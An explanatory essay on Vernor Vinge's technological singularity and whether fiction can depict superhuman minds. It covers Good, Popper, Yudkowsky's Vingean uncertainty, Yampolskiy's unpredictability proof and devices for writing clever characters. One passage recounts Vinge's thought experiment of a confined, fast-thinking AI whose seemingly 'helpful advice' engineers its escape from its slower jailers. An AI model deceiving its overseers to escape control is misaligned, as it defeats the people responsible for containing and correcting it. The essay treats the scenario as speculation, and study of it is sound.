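# Can worlds after a technological singularity be depicted?

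## What did Vernor Vinge claim, and why?

Vernor Vinge used the phrase "technological singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates minds smarter than human ones. Vinge (1944–2024) was an American science fiction writer who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 (SF Encyclopedia, *Vinge, Vernor*). He thought that such minds would probably arrive early in the twenty-first century, and that people living before then could not work out what the world would be like afterwards.

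The second belief is awkward for a science fiction writer. Vinge wrote "hard" science fiction, whose authors try to keep to known science and usually build their worlds by extrapolation, carrying present knowledge and trends forward. If extrapolation stops working at the singularity, nobody can write about the world beyond it, or at least not honestly. Vinge held this view for decades, though he wavered somewhat about how strongly to put it. He came to it through a story he failed to write, well before he had a word for the problem.

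### A chimpanzee, then a human

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, during his last year of high school, and the magazine *Analog* published it in March 1966. According to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, the hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee with surgically enhanced, human-level intelligence and a wireless link that experimenters have added to his brain. Machine-enhanced bodies already appeared in magazine stories of the time. Earlier writers had used them to make a character stronger or to raise doubts about the character's identity, according to Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). Vinge wanted to imagine what it would be like to think better.

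A human author can write about Norman, a chimpanzee raised to the human level, because the author can think whatever Norman thinks. In the natural sequel, a human being would have the operation. Vinge thought this was the important story, but he never wrote it. He did try something similar, and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

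The letter is known only through Vinge's recollection. He quoted its opening in a note to "Bookworm, Run!" in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry in an online reference work, reproduces the note. The wording has changed in retelling. On a web page titled *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, Campbell tells Vinge that neither of them can write the story and that nobody can. Neither version includes Campbell's reasons, so the letter is better evidence of what Vinge learned from it than of what Campbell believed. Vinge learned to keep superhuman characters out of sight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later generalized this lesson into what he named Vinge's Law, which states that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

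Vinge seems to have been troubled most by how little he had assumed. He wrote in the note that he had tried "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". If surgeons can raise a chimpanzee's intelligence to the level of a human's, it takes no more imagination to suppose that they can raise a human's by a comparable amount. The author can easily state that this happens, but he cannot write the patient's thoughts.

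### From *Omni* to NASA

Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used the word "singularity" for this in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He then wrote a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he later listed the column as his first "fling" in print at the subject.

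The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes the column's central passage. Vinge wrote that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He concluded that writers cannot realistically extrapolate to an interstellar future, and that a writer who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between.

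The war is there to slow technology down. Without it, technology would produce superhuman minds long before it reached the stars, so a writer who wanted starships would have to set the story after the singularity. A catastrophe sets technology back far enough that people like the author and the readers are still in charge a century later. Nobody can write about the future that goes well, because only disaster keeps the world intelligible. This result is gloomy, and Vinge meant it to be a little absurd. He told Blaschke that he found it sad, since he loved stories on the grandest scale and neither he nor his audience were posthumans (beings that humans made or became, with abilities far beyond human ones).

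Vinge stated the claim more clearly in his 1987 note, where he described a singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He explained the breakdown by comparing Mark Twain, a bright nineteenth-century man who could have predicted television, with a dog, which never could. Twain lacked a great deal of physics and engineering, but he had the same sort of mind as the people who later built television sets, and he would have understood them if given the missing facts. No amount of information would help the dog. Vinge suggested that authors facing the singularity are in the dog's position but have been behaving as if they were in Twain's. He concluded that the best they can do is "creep up on the Singularity, and hang ten at its edge" ("hang ten" is a surfing term for standing with all ten toes over the front of the board). In his view, then, writers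 could still depict the approach to the singularity, right up to the last moment.

Vinge made his fullest statement of the claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented to engineers that March at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He said science fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the singularity's effect, as more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". Olaf Stapledon, the British author of *Star Maker*, could set his most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead, but Vinge's contemporaries found that their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even an empire of a few planets now seemed to belong to posthumans, as galactic empires once had.

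This is thin evidence. Vinge was reporting his own experience and his impression of his colleagues, and a writer who feels a wall may only have run out of ideas. On a related point, he admitted that he might simply be losing his imagination with age. It counts for something that, as he told Blaschke, people who thought about technical progress kept running into the same problem, mostly independently. But writers kept producing hard science fiction, and in 2003 Vinge described his profession's "bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of its plots. The case for the wall therefore has to rest on the argument behind it.

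### Von Neumann and Good

In the 1993 essay, a singularity is a point at which existing models must be discarded and "a new reality rules". Its cause is always the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. Vinge listed four routes, any of which would be enough: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, the link between people and computers could grow so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. Ten years later he told Blaschke that he meant beings smarter than humans in every way in which people think of humans as smart and creative.

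The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving normally and may go to infinity, and from physics, where it means the center of a black hole. Vinge claimed only a loose likeness to either. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that nothing need become infinite. He took from mathematics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly, and from physics the idea that what lies beyond is harder to know. He also denied that being a mathematician gave him any special authority on the subject.

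John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, applied the word "singularity" to history before Vinge did, in a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. The only record of this is one sentence in a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. In it, Ulam (1958) recalled discussing the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The sentence does not mention superhuman minds, and it directly follows a worry of von Neumann's that humanity might lose its interest in science.

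In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said that von Neumann had shared half of his idea, that the future would become unknowable, but had given it a different cause. Even this overstates the overlap. Ulam wrote that human affairs "as we know them, could not continue" past the singularity, but that does not necessarily make the future unknowable, because people can sometimes see clearly that a way of life is ending and what will replace it. Vinge and von Neumann clearly differed on whether a singularity requires superhuman minds. To judge by Ulam's sentence, von Neumann thought accelerating progress was enough. Vinge thought superhuman minds were essential, and that without them people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. An author could presumably write about that outcome, since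 the characters would still be human.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, came much closer. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since that includes designing machines, it could design better machines, which could design better ones again, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge adopted Good's account of the explosion almost entirely.

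Vinge disagreed with Good about where an intelligence explosion would lead. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he had in mind a machine that people would use. Vinge answered that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Good was also describing how intelligence might grow, and in the passage that Vinge quotes he makes no claim about what people can foresee. Vinge added the conclusion that we cannot know or write what comes after the explosion.

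### The reasoning, step by step

Vinge never set the argument out formally. Put together from his essay and interviews, it goes roughly like this:

1. Technology produces minds smarter than any human's.
2. Those minds take over invention, including the invention of further minds, and invention speeds up.
3. From then on, what happens in the world depends mainly on minds that humans cannot model.
4. So people before the change cannot work out what the world after it is like, and human authors cannot write it.

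For the second step, Vinge relied on a comparison with evolution. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, and natural selection tests a change only through whether the creatures that have it live or die. In his phrase, the world acts as its own simulator. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would be to humans roughly what humans are to other animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if at all, might then come within a century.

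This makes the future fast, but not yet unknowable. An author in 1993 who was sure that the next century would hold a million years of ordinary human progress would have had a hard job, but much the same job as Stapledon, who wrote about the next several million years anyway. Unknowability comes from the third step, which Vinge put most plainly in the 2001 *Locus* interview. He said that because the creative impetus "would not be from us", the outcome would be in some sense unknowable. Forecasters and novelists ordinarily predict people by asking what they themselves would want or try in the same position. That method fails when the mind making the decisions can think of things that they cannot.

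Vinge's support for the third step is almost entirely analogy. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that he had only analogies for what happens a month or two after the singularity, and offered the rise of humankind among the animals. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, compared events beyond the singularity to opera as a flatworm might imagine it. In an interview the next year, he used the example of a goldfish, which could not understand the interview. These comparisons establish that one mind can lie wholly beyond another, but not that humans would be in the goldfish's place, because humans have language, write things down, and can reason in general terms about minds unlike their own.

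Vinge also did not settle how strong the conclusion was. He told Kelly (1995), in the *Wired* interview *Singular Visionary*, that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. In the 2005 talk, he called them "intrinsically less knowable" than the results of earlier inventions, and called a story about characters slipping beyond human understanding "nearly impossible". This weaker version leaves novelists considerably more room. His flatworm comparison, two years later, returned to the strong version.

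Another difficulty is who counts as "we". At the 1982 conference Vinge met Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, who agreed with everything except the name. Moravec said that anyone who took part in the change would find it smooth and perfectly clear, and that he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge recounted this objection to his own view in a 2008 conversation, which Orban (2024) published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He placed himself more firmly than most people among those who think we cannot see past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which no light returns. But he granted that the point might be moot if humans became smarter on the way. That would help the participants, but not an author writing now, at the ordinary human level, for readers at the same level, and Vinge had been worrying about that author since Campbell's letter.

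### Weak and strong superhumanity

"Smarter than human" can mean two things, which pose very different problems for a writer. Vinge distinguished them in his reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine their results. Vinge compared such a machine to a person locked in a house with only a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take up about half a minute of the masters' time. Over some years, as the prisoner experienced them, Vinge thought the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring about an escape. He called a mind like this, similar to a human one but much faster, weakly superhuman.

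Strong superhumanity is a mind better in kind than a human one. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what this would be like, so he gave a thought experiment instead of a definition. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life, and he plainly expected the answer no. In the 1993 text he added in brackets that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" and then run fast might be another matter. This aside is missing from the version he annotated in 2003, but it is worth keeping because it attributes the difference to how the mind is built, which a person might in principle change.

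Vinge's claim about writing depends on the strong kind of superhumanity. Speed alone causes an author little trouble, since the author can spend months on a puzzle and let the character solve it in seconds, a trick that Arbital credits to the novelist Larry Niven. Vinge's own example of the captive and the slow jailers illustrates this, though he may not have noticed. It is a story about a superhuman mind, told in a few sentences, that any reader can follow. A whole society of fast minds would be harder to depict, because it could do more science in a month than any author could reconstruct in a lifetime, and the author would have to leave most of it vague. But that is still Twain's kind of ignorance, since a human being could have the missing thoughts, given the time.

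Extra months of work do not help an author depict a strongly superhuman mind, just as a thousand years of thinking would not give the dog human insight. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence tacitly assumed the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. He guessed that strongly superhuman beings would probably communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a single self-awareness might grow or shrink to suit the problem. Vinge suspected that even good and evil, as usually understood, presuppose separate and unchanging minds that can communicate only slowly. Most novels presuppose such minds too, since they need a limited number of characters who stay roughly themselves and do not know what the others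 are thinking.

This adds a second obstacle to the one Campbell's letter raised. The author can't think the character's thoughts, and there may also be no character, in the usual sense, to think them. Yet Vinge was describing a world he had called unknowable, and his audience could follow him.

### The dates

In 1993, Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence would come within thirty years, which was soon enough to matter to working novelists. The writer Charles Platt had teased that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

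He based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, though he knew this was an uncertain basis. He reported that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of a human brain. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of that power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, so the machines could be short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, the singularity might never come.

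Vinge reviewed the essay in 2003, and *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) prints his comments alongside the text. He still thought the range reasonable. He also added what he now considered the strongest argument against a singularity, which he had left out ten years before: people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly stated this as a law that the most software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add the same amount to what programs could do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only slow, steady growth in software.

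In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2004), the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling called the singularity an end-of-history notion that was showing its age, and observed that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. This was a weak objection, because 2005 was the earliest date that would not have surprised Vinge. In notes for a July 2010 lecture, Vinge (2010) said that he still held to his schedule and thought the singularity was the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe. In December 2026, with four years of his range left, AI programs write software and prove mathematical theorems, but they do not yet surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect, the standard he set in those notes.

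## What exactly is said to be impossible?

Besides his complaint about extrapolation, Vinge made a second one in the 1983 *Omni* column. He wrote that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction). This complaint is different because people can fail to predict something and still understand it once it arrives.

Later writers blurred the difference further. In a definition that the website Nanotechnology Now reprints, Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, described a time beyond which nothing "can reliably be conceived". The Australian writer Damien Broderick (2012) wrote of a future taking forms that "we cannot even begin to imagine". Predicting, conceiving, imagining and understanding are different abilities, and a novelist does not need all of them.

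### Five claims

At least five claims run together in this kind of language:

1. Nobody can forecast the world after the singularity.
2. No author can work out what a superhuman mind would think or do.
3. No author can describe such a world even from outside, by what a bystander would see of it.
4. No human reader could understand a true description of it.
5. Readers could understand a true description but would not care about it.

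Only successful forecasts could refute the claim about forecasting. They would have to be specific enough to be proved wrong, and enough of them would have to come true to rule out luck, so the claim cannot be fully tested until after the event. Even if it is true, authors may still be able to depict superhuman minds, because forecasts can fail for many reasons unrelated to intelligence. For example, nobody can forecast who will govern Italy in thirty years, but novelists can easily invent the thoughts of an Italian prime minister.

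Campbell's claim in his letter to Vinge was probably about superhuman minds. An author would refute it by working out, unaided, what such a mind would do in a situation where the cleverest people would do something else. Even if no author can do this, an author may still be able to describe the world around the mind. Journalists wrote good reports of the 1997 match in which IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though they could never have found its moves themselves.

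One good book would refute the claim about outside description. It would need enough detail to be more than a label, and its superhuman minds would have to affect what the bystander sees. But even if nobody can write that book, readers might understand a true account that reached them some other way, since following an account is generally easier than inventing one. Nobody in 1400 could have accurately described a modern hospital, but a patient reader of the time could have followed a description that explained germs at length.

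The claim about understanding is the strongest of the five, since anyone who could not understand any true description could hardly write one on purpose. Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, took this to be what Vinge meant. In Brad Ideas' *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), he defined the singularity as a shift so vast that people before it are "actually incapable of understanding it". He compared them to humans before language, who could not have grasped poetry however long someone spent explaining it. Vinge's comparison with the dog supports this claim, if it supports any, because the dog is unable to understand rather than just bad at guessing. One ordinary person who learned a true account and could then answer new questions about it would refute the claim.

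The claim about interest contradicts the claim about understanding. Vinge's regret that neither he nor his audience were posthumans could express either one. Readers can test the claim about interest now. A story about posthuman lives that absorbed ordinary readers would refute it, unless the characters were simply familiar people under other names. That exception matters because one useful approach that the SF Encyclopedia lists for such stories is to include central characters who are untypical of their posthuman world and with whom today's readers can empathize.

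### A story does not have to come true

The claim about forecasting is the easiest of the five to believe, and it limits fiction the least, because a novelist can depict a future without being able to predict the real one. People kept reading George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* after 1984 came and Britain had no Big Brother.

The claim is a problem only for fiction that aims at realistic extrapolation, which is the kind Vinge wrote. The author of such fiction promises that the story could happen, not that it will, by steps from the present that a well-informed reader would accept. If one of those steps is a decision by a mind that nobody can model, the author can still write the story but can't keep that promise, because there are no grounds for thinking this outcome likelier than another.

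Vinge seems to have accepted this. In an email discussion of his idea (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he wrote that the idea left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. He added that he liked to speculate about that world, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

A critic who complains that the real posthuman world would be stranger than the one in a book is making a vague forecast. Someone who thinks that nobody can know anything about that world cannot fault any depiction of it as inaccurate, even one that closely resembles the present.

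### The center of the black hole and its edge

In 1983, Vinge compared the singularity to the "knotted space-time" at the center of a black hole. Stewart Brand, in "The Singularity", a chapter of his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science break down there, and with them the ability to predict the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained Vinge's analogy similarly in a letter to a programming magazine, which he reposted as *What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky 2001). He wrote that everyone's models fail in a future that contains minds smarter than the modellers, just as physicists' models fail at the center of a black hole.

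The event horizon is the outer edge of a black hole, and Wikipedia's *Black holes in fiction* credits the physicist David Finkelstein with identifying it in 1958. Brand had applied the idea to technology by late 1993, when he introduced the magazine version of Vinge's essay in *Whole Earth Review* and wondered whether people were approaching a metaphorical "event horizon" beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable. He may not have been the first to use the image, but he did not get it from Vinge's essay, which never mentions a horizon.

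Writers then mostly compared the singularity to a black hole's edge, the event horizon, rather than its center. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, insisted that the metaphor had always been the event horizon, which is not true of Vinge's column. Vinge himself was using the event horizon metaphor by 2008. Tim Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, complained that people who describe the singularity cannot decide whether they mean the center or the event horizon.

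The choice matters because the theory fails at the center, even for an observer there, whereas at the horizon it still works and only the information is missing. Someone outside the horizon can therefore calculate what it should be like inside. Kurzweil relied on this when he argued that seeing past the singularity is difficult rather than impossible. An author has plenty to work with at a horizon, but very little at the center unless somebody supplies a better theory.

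Vinge's 1987 note allowed for new models. But the characters in his *Across Realtime* stories, as Brand quotes them, add that "those new models are beyond our intelligence", which changes the claim from one about forecasting to one about understanding.

Neither comparison holds up. A black hole's horizon stops signals from coming out, but no signals reach us from any part of the future, so we know even about next week only by inference. Our foresight depends on how well that inference works, and the image of a horizon gives no reason why it should stop working at one particular date. Tyler pointed out that some things are unpredictable a few seconds ahead while others are highly predictable over billions of years. Superhuman minds might make politics impossible to forecast long before they affected the Sun. The same objection applies to the comparison with the center, since Vinge's "old models"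 are a mixed collection and need not all fail together.

The boundary also moves with the observer. *The event horizon is near*, on naml.us, describes an event horizon as a limit that looks fixed from a distance but always appears further down to someone falling in. People living through history are like the person falling in. Michael Lorrey argued in the 1998 discussion that nobody would ever reach the singularity, because people would be able to imagine further ahead as their intelligence grew.

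Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, called the singularity a "traveling mirage". An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, he argued, so someone who graphed progress in 1800 would have thought the singularity was about to arrive. This argument works against people who infer the singularity from a graph, but not against Vinge, who defined it by an event, the creation of a smarter mind.

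In a message of September 1998, Vinge partly agreed that the boundary moves. He granted that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives on the other side. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. The child in some sense includes the embryo, but he thought it wrong to say that the embryo had reached its horizon.

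Templeton proposed a more modest metaphor, the blind corner. The road is continuous, but drivers cannot see around the turn until they get there. He admitted that this leaves out the acceleration, but it has fewer faults than either part of the black hole metaphor.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Some of the confusion comes from related ideas that share the name "singularity". In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He gave each a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one.

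The core claim of accelerating change is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The intelligence explosion is Good's idea of minds that design better minds. In the strong version, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until minds vastly more powerful than human ones exist.

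Yudkowsky named Vinge as the only advocate of the event horizon view. Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind, and weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after such minds appear is "absolutely unpredictable", because a person would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. For example, anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess at its level.

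Yudkowsky was describing this argument, not endorsing it. Its premise concerns only Deep Blue's moves, so it is far from showing that nobody can forecast anything. A spectator who cannot name the next move still knows that it will be legal. The example does support the claim about minds, at least where their exact choices are concerned.

He mainly complained that people mix the schools together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending the curve of computing power to 2099 means forecasting a world full of minds that, on the event horizon view, nobody can predict. It also means assuming that those minds will not speed up the curve.

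*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) does nearly all of this in one sentence. Kurzweil put a human brain at between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second and the civilization of 2099 at 10<sup>60</sup>, and asked how people with such brains could imagine what that civilization would be capable of thinking and doing. A person can consistently forecast how powerful the machines will be while doubting that anyone can work out their thoughts, though the forecast may still be wrong. The intelligence explosion concerns how fast the change comes. If Good was right about it, a writer who meets Vinge's wall will meet it suddenly, but there may be no wall.

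### Popper's older barrier

The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that the future cannot be predicted, without mentioning superhuman minds. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) argues against historicism, the view that scholars can find laws of history and use them to predict its course. In the outline reproduced on the blog ayjay, Popper reasons that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, that there can be no science of history to match theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

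The argument depends on the premise about knowledge. The reason for this premise is that predicting a discovery in full amounts to making it. Someone who predicted the theory of relativity in 1890, in enough detail to use it, would already have had the theory, so it would no longer have been a future discovery.

Popper's argument is sound about the content of a discovery, but it covers less than his conclusion suggests. People imagined flying machines centuries before anyone could build one, and they could think about what flight would do to warfare without knowing how a wing works. Science fiction writers rely on this when they give characters a starship and leave out the engineering, because the story needs only what the ship does. The argument also doesn't apply to things that don't depend on new knowledge, such as how many people now aged twenty could still be alive in fifty years.

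If Popper was right, part of Vinge's wall has existed for as long as science has. Jules Verne faced it too, and it stopped neither him nor Vinge from extrapolating. Faster progress brings this part of the wall closer because more discoveries will be made before any given date, but ordinary human progress could also have that effect.

Superhuman minds add two difficulties to the one Popper described. In Popper's case, the users of the unknown discoveries are still people, so an author can guess what they will want. Vinge thought this method would fail with superhuman minds. Popper's barrier is also temporary, because people can learn a discovery once somebody has made it. If Vinge's comparison with the dog is right, some discoveries would stay out of human reach even after a superhuman mind had made them and tried to explain them.

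## Can an author write a character smarter than the author?

Vinge's Law, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, applies the claim about superhuman minds to fiction. Arbital pairs it with a nonfiction version, Vinge's Principle, which holds that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do. The word "significantly" allows for characters who are somewhat smarter than their authors.

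Both versions rest on the chess argument that anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by copying them. Similarly, an author who could write down what a brilliant general would order in any situation could command an army as well as the general.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), recast this argument as a proof by contradiction. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted to show that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its ultimate goals. His proof runs as follows:

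1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The third step is the weak one. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out that a person could, in principle, work through all of Deep Blue's computations on paper and get its exact move. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, without sleep, the person would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its play. They would predict the move perfectly while still being bad at chess. So the third step holds only for someone who predicts, unaided, about as fast as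 the system decides. Arbital's statement of the principle includes a similar condition, since it concerns prediction "without machine aid".

Novelists have plenty of time, but extra time helps them only with thinking they already know how to do. A person would need a copy of the chess computer Deep Blue's program to work out its moves by hand, and nobody has the program of a superhuman general.

The proof also shows only that the predictor will get at least one decision wrong, and gives no reason to think it will get most of them wrong. Someone who guessed a stronger player's moves with 90 percent accuracy would get every move of a 40-move game right only about once in 68 games. On average the guesser would miss four moves a game, and those four might account for the stronger player's whole advantage. Yampolskiy accepts this limit, writing that unpredictability does not rule out statistical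 prediction that does better than chance.

In some situations, greater intelligence also gives no advantage. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, in which even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the game. Vinge's Principle therefore applies only to activities too complicated for anyone to do perfectly. A superhuman mind in a burning room with one door will presumably use the door, and much of what any character does in a day is just as predictable. An author can write those parts without being especially clever.

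Finally, Yampolskiy's proof covers only actions, not results, and this is its most useful gap for a novelist. He notes that Deep Blue's developers did not know which move it would make on a given turn, but could predict that it would try to win.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vingean uncertainty is being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being fairly sure that it will achieve its goal. Yudkowsky illustrated it in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) with a lift to the airport. A visitor to a strange city cannot guess which way a local friend will turn at any intersection, but can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport. The visitor needs to know only that the friend wants to get there, plans competently and knows the city, not any of the streets or even where the drive begins.

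Suppose a spectator who knows only the rules of chess watches a much stronger player, and each position offers 20 legal moves. The spectator has no idea which move is best, so gives each a probability of 5 percent. The chance of correctly predicting 40 of the player's moves in a row is then 0.05<sup>40</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>52</sup>.

To predict the result, the spectator can use the Elo system, with which chess federations rate players on their past results. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

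E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players have a *d* of 0 and an expected score of 0.5. For a gap of 800 points, the power of ten is 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, which is about 0.99. The spectator has practically no chance of naming the moves, yet can expect the stronger player to take 99 points out of every 100. The formula contains nothing about how to play chess.

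Doubts about every step need not add up to doubt about the result. To show why, Yudkowsky invented a second program, which Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* calls RandomBlue. At each turn, an amateur writes down a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue draws its own move at random from those probabilities. The amateur therefore has the same expectations about both programs at any single turn. If the amateur knows nothing and writes 5 percent beside all 20 possible moves, RandomBlue is equally likely to pick any of them and will lose to almost anyone who can play chess, while Deep Blue will beat almost anyone.

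The two programs can share a list of probabilities and still differ this much because the 5 percent means something different in each case. RandomBlue has a real 5 percent chance of making each move, as if it rolled a twenty-sided die. Deep Blue's search already determines which of the 20 moves it will make, so the 5 percent expresses only the amateur's ignorance of the result. With unlimited power to calculate, the amateur could find that move and assign it 100 percent. Even without that power, the amateur knows that Deep Blue will pick whichever move it rates highest, a fact the list leaves out.

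Suppose the amateur knows a little chess and gives a probability of only 1 percent to a move that seems to throw away the queen. If Deep Blue makes this move, it has rated the move above all the others. The amateur should conclude that the sacrifice is far better than it looked, probably better than the best move the amateur had seen, and that the game is going worse for the amateur than expected. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the amateur learns nothing about its merits, because it was chosen at random. The amateur should remain 99 percent sure that Deep Blue would have played something else, and can take the queen.

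Being hard to predict is therefore not a sign of intelligence. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The rule can't be used in reverse to infer intelligence from surprise, because RandomBlue surprises people constantly and plays terribly. Many fictional geniuses are closer to RandomBlue than to Deep Blue. They say odd things and keep odd hours, which is supposed to suggest depth. A reader has reason to be impressed only when the odd behavior turns out to have been right.

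Having the character turn out to be right isn't enough either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that predicting a result without the steps is unremarkable, since a thermostat allows the same thing. A person who sets one to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for months without being able to predict when the heating will come on. The objection is fair, because part of Vingean uncertainty arises with anything that steers toward a goal. But people can easily understand each thing a thermostat does. They could not have found a smarter agent's action themselves, and they may not see why it works even after watching it. Fiction about a superhuman character has to convey this gap in understanding somehow.

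### What an author can fake

An author who writes about a superhuman strategist is no better than an amateur at finding the strategist's moves, but has complete control of the results. The obvious way to use that control is to state what the character wants, leave out the reasoning, and show the character succeeding. This is a legitimate use of Vingean uncertainty, but slightly too easy. The rules of chess determine who has won, whereas a novelist can simply choose the winner, so readers can't judge how clever a character is from a victory alone. They need to know beforehand what the character was up against and what would count as cheating.

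The method is nevertheless hard to avoid, for a reason Yudkowsky illustrated with Garry Kasparov. If Yudkowsky tried to guess Kasparov's next move, he could only look for the best move he himself could find. He would do the same for an ordinary grandmaster, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov was the better player showed only in his prediction of who would win. Similarly, an author who asks "What is the smartest thing to do here?" for a clever character and again for a brilliant one will get the same answer twice. Unless the author does extra work on the second answer, the two characters can differ only in how things turn out for them.

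Yudkowsky's advice to writers is mostly about this extra work. In December 2014, katydee announced on the forum LessWrong, in *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, that Yudkowsky had just finished a series of posts on writing intelligent characters. Arbital summarizes three ways the guide offers to get around Vinge's Law to a limited extent.

An author can go back and plant the means of a solution in earlier chapters, whereas the character has to solve the problem on the spot. If the heroine must escape from a cell in chapter twelve, the author can revise chapter three so that she picks up a length of wire. The author can also choose only problems the character can solve, while the character appears able to handle whatever comes up. Finally, the author can decide that a plan that sounds good works, without having to find the unforeseen problems that often make such plans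 fail in real life.

The first two devices work because the author can start with a solution and build a problem around it, while the character has to start with the problem and find the solution. Composers of chess problems often work this way, beginning with an elegant checkmate and arranging the pieces until it is hard to find. A good composer can produce a position that would take them hours to solve if they hadn't composed it. The author also has more time than the character, and may spend months on one second of the character's thought.

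The third device takes less effort and is the most likely to annoy a careful reader. A plan with nine steps that all go right looks like luck or favoritism unless the author has shown why each step was likely to succeed.

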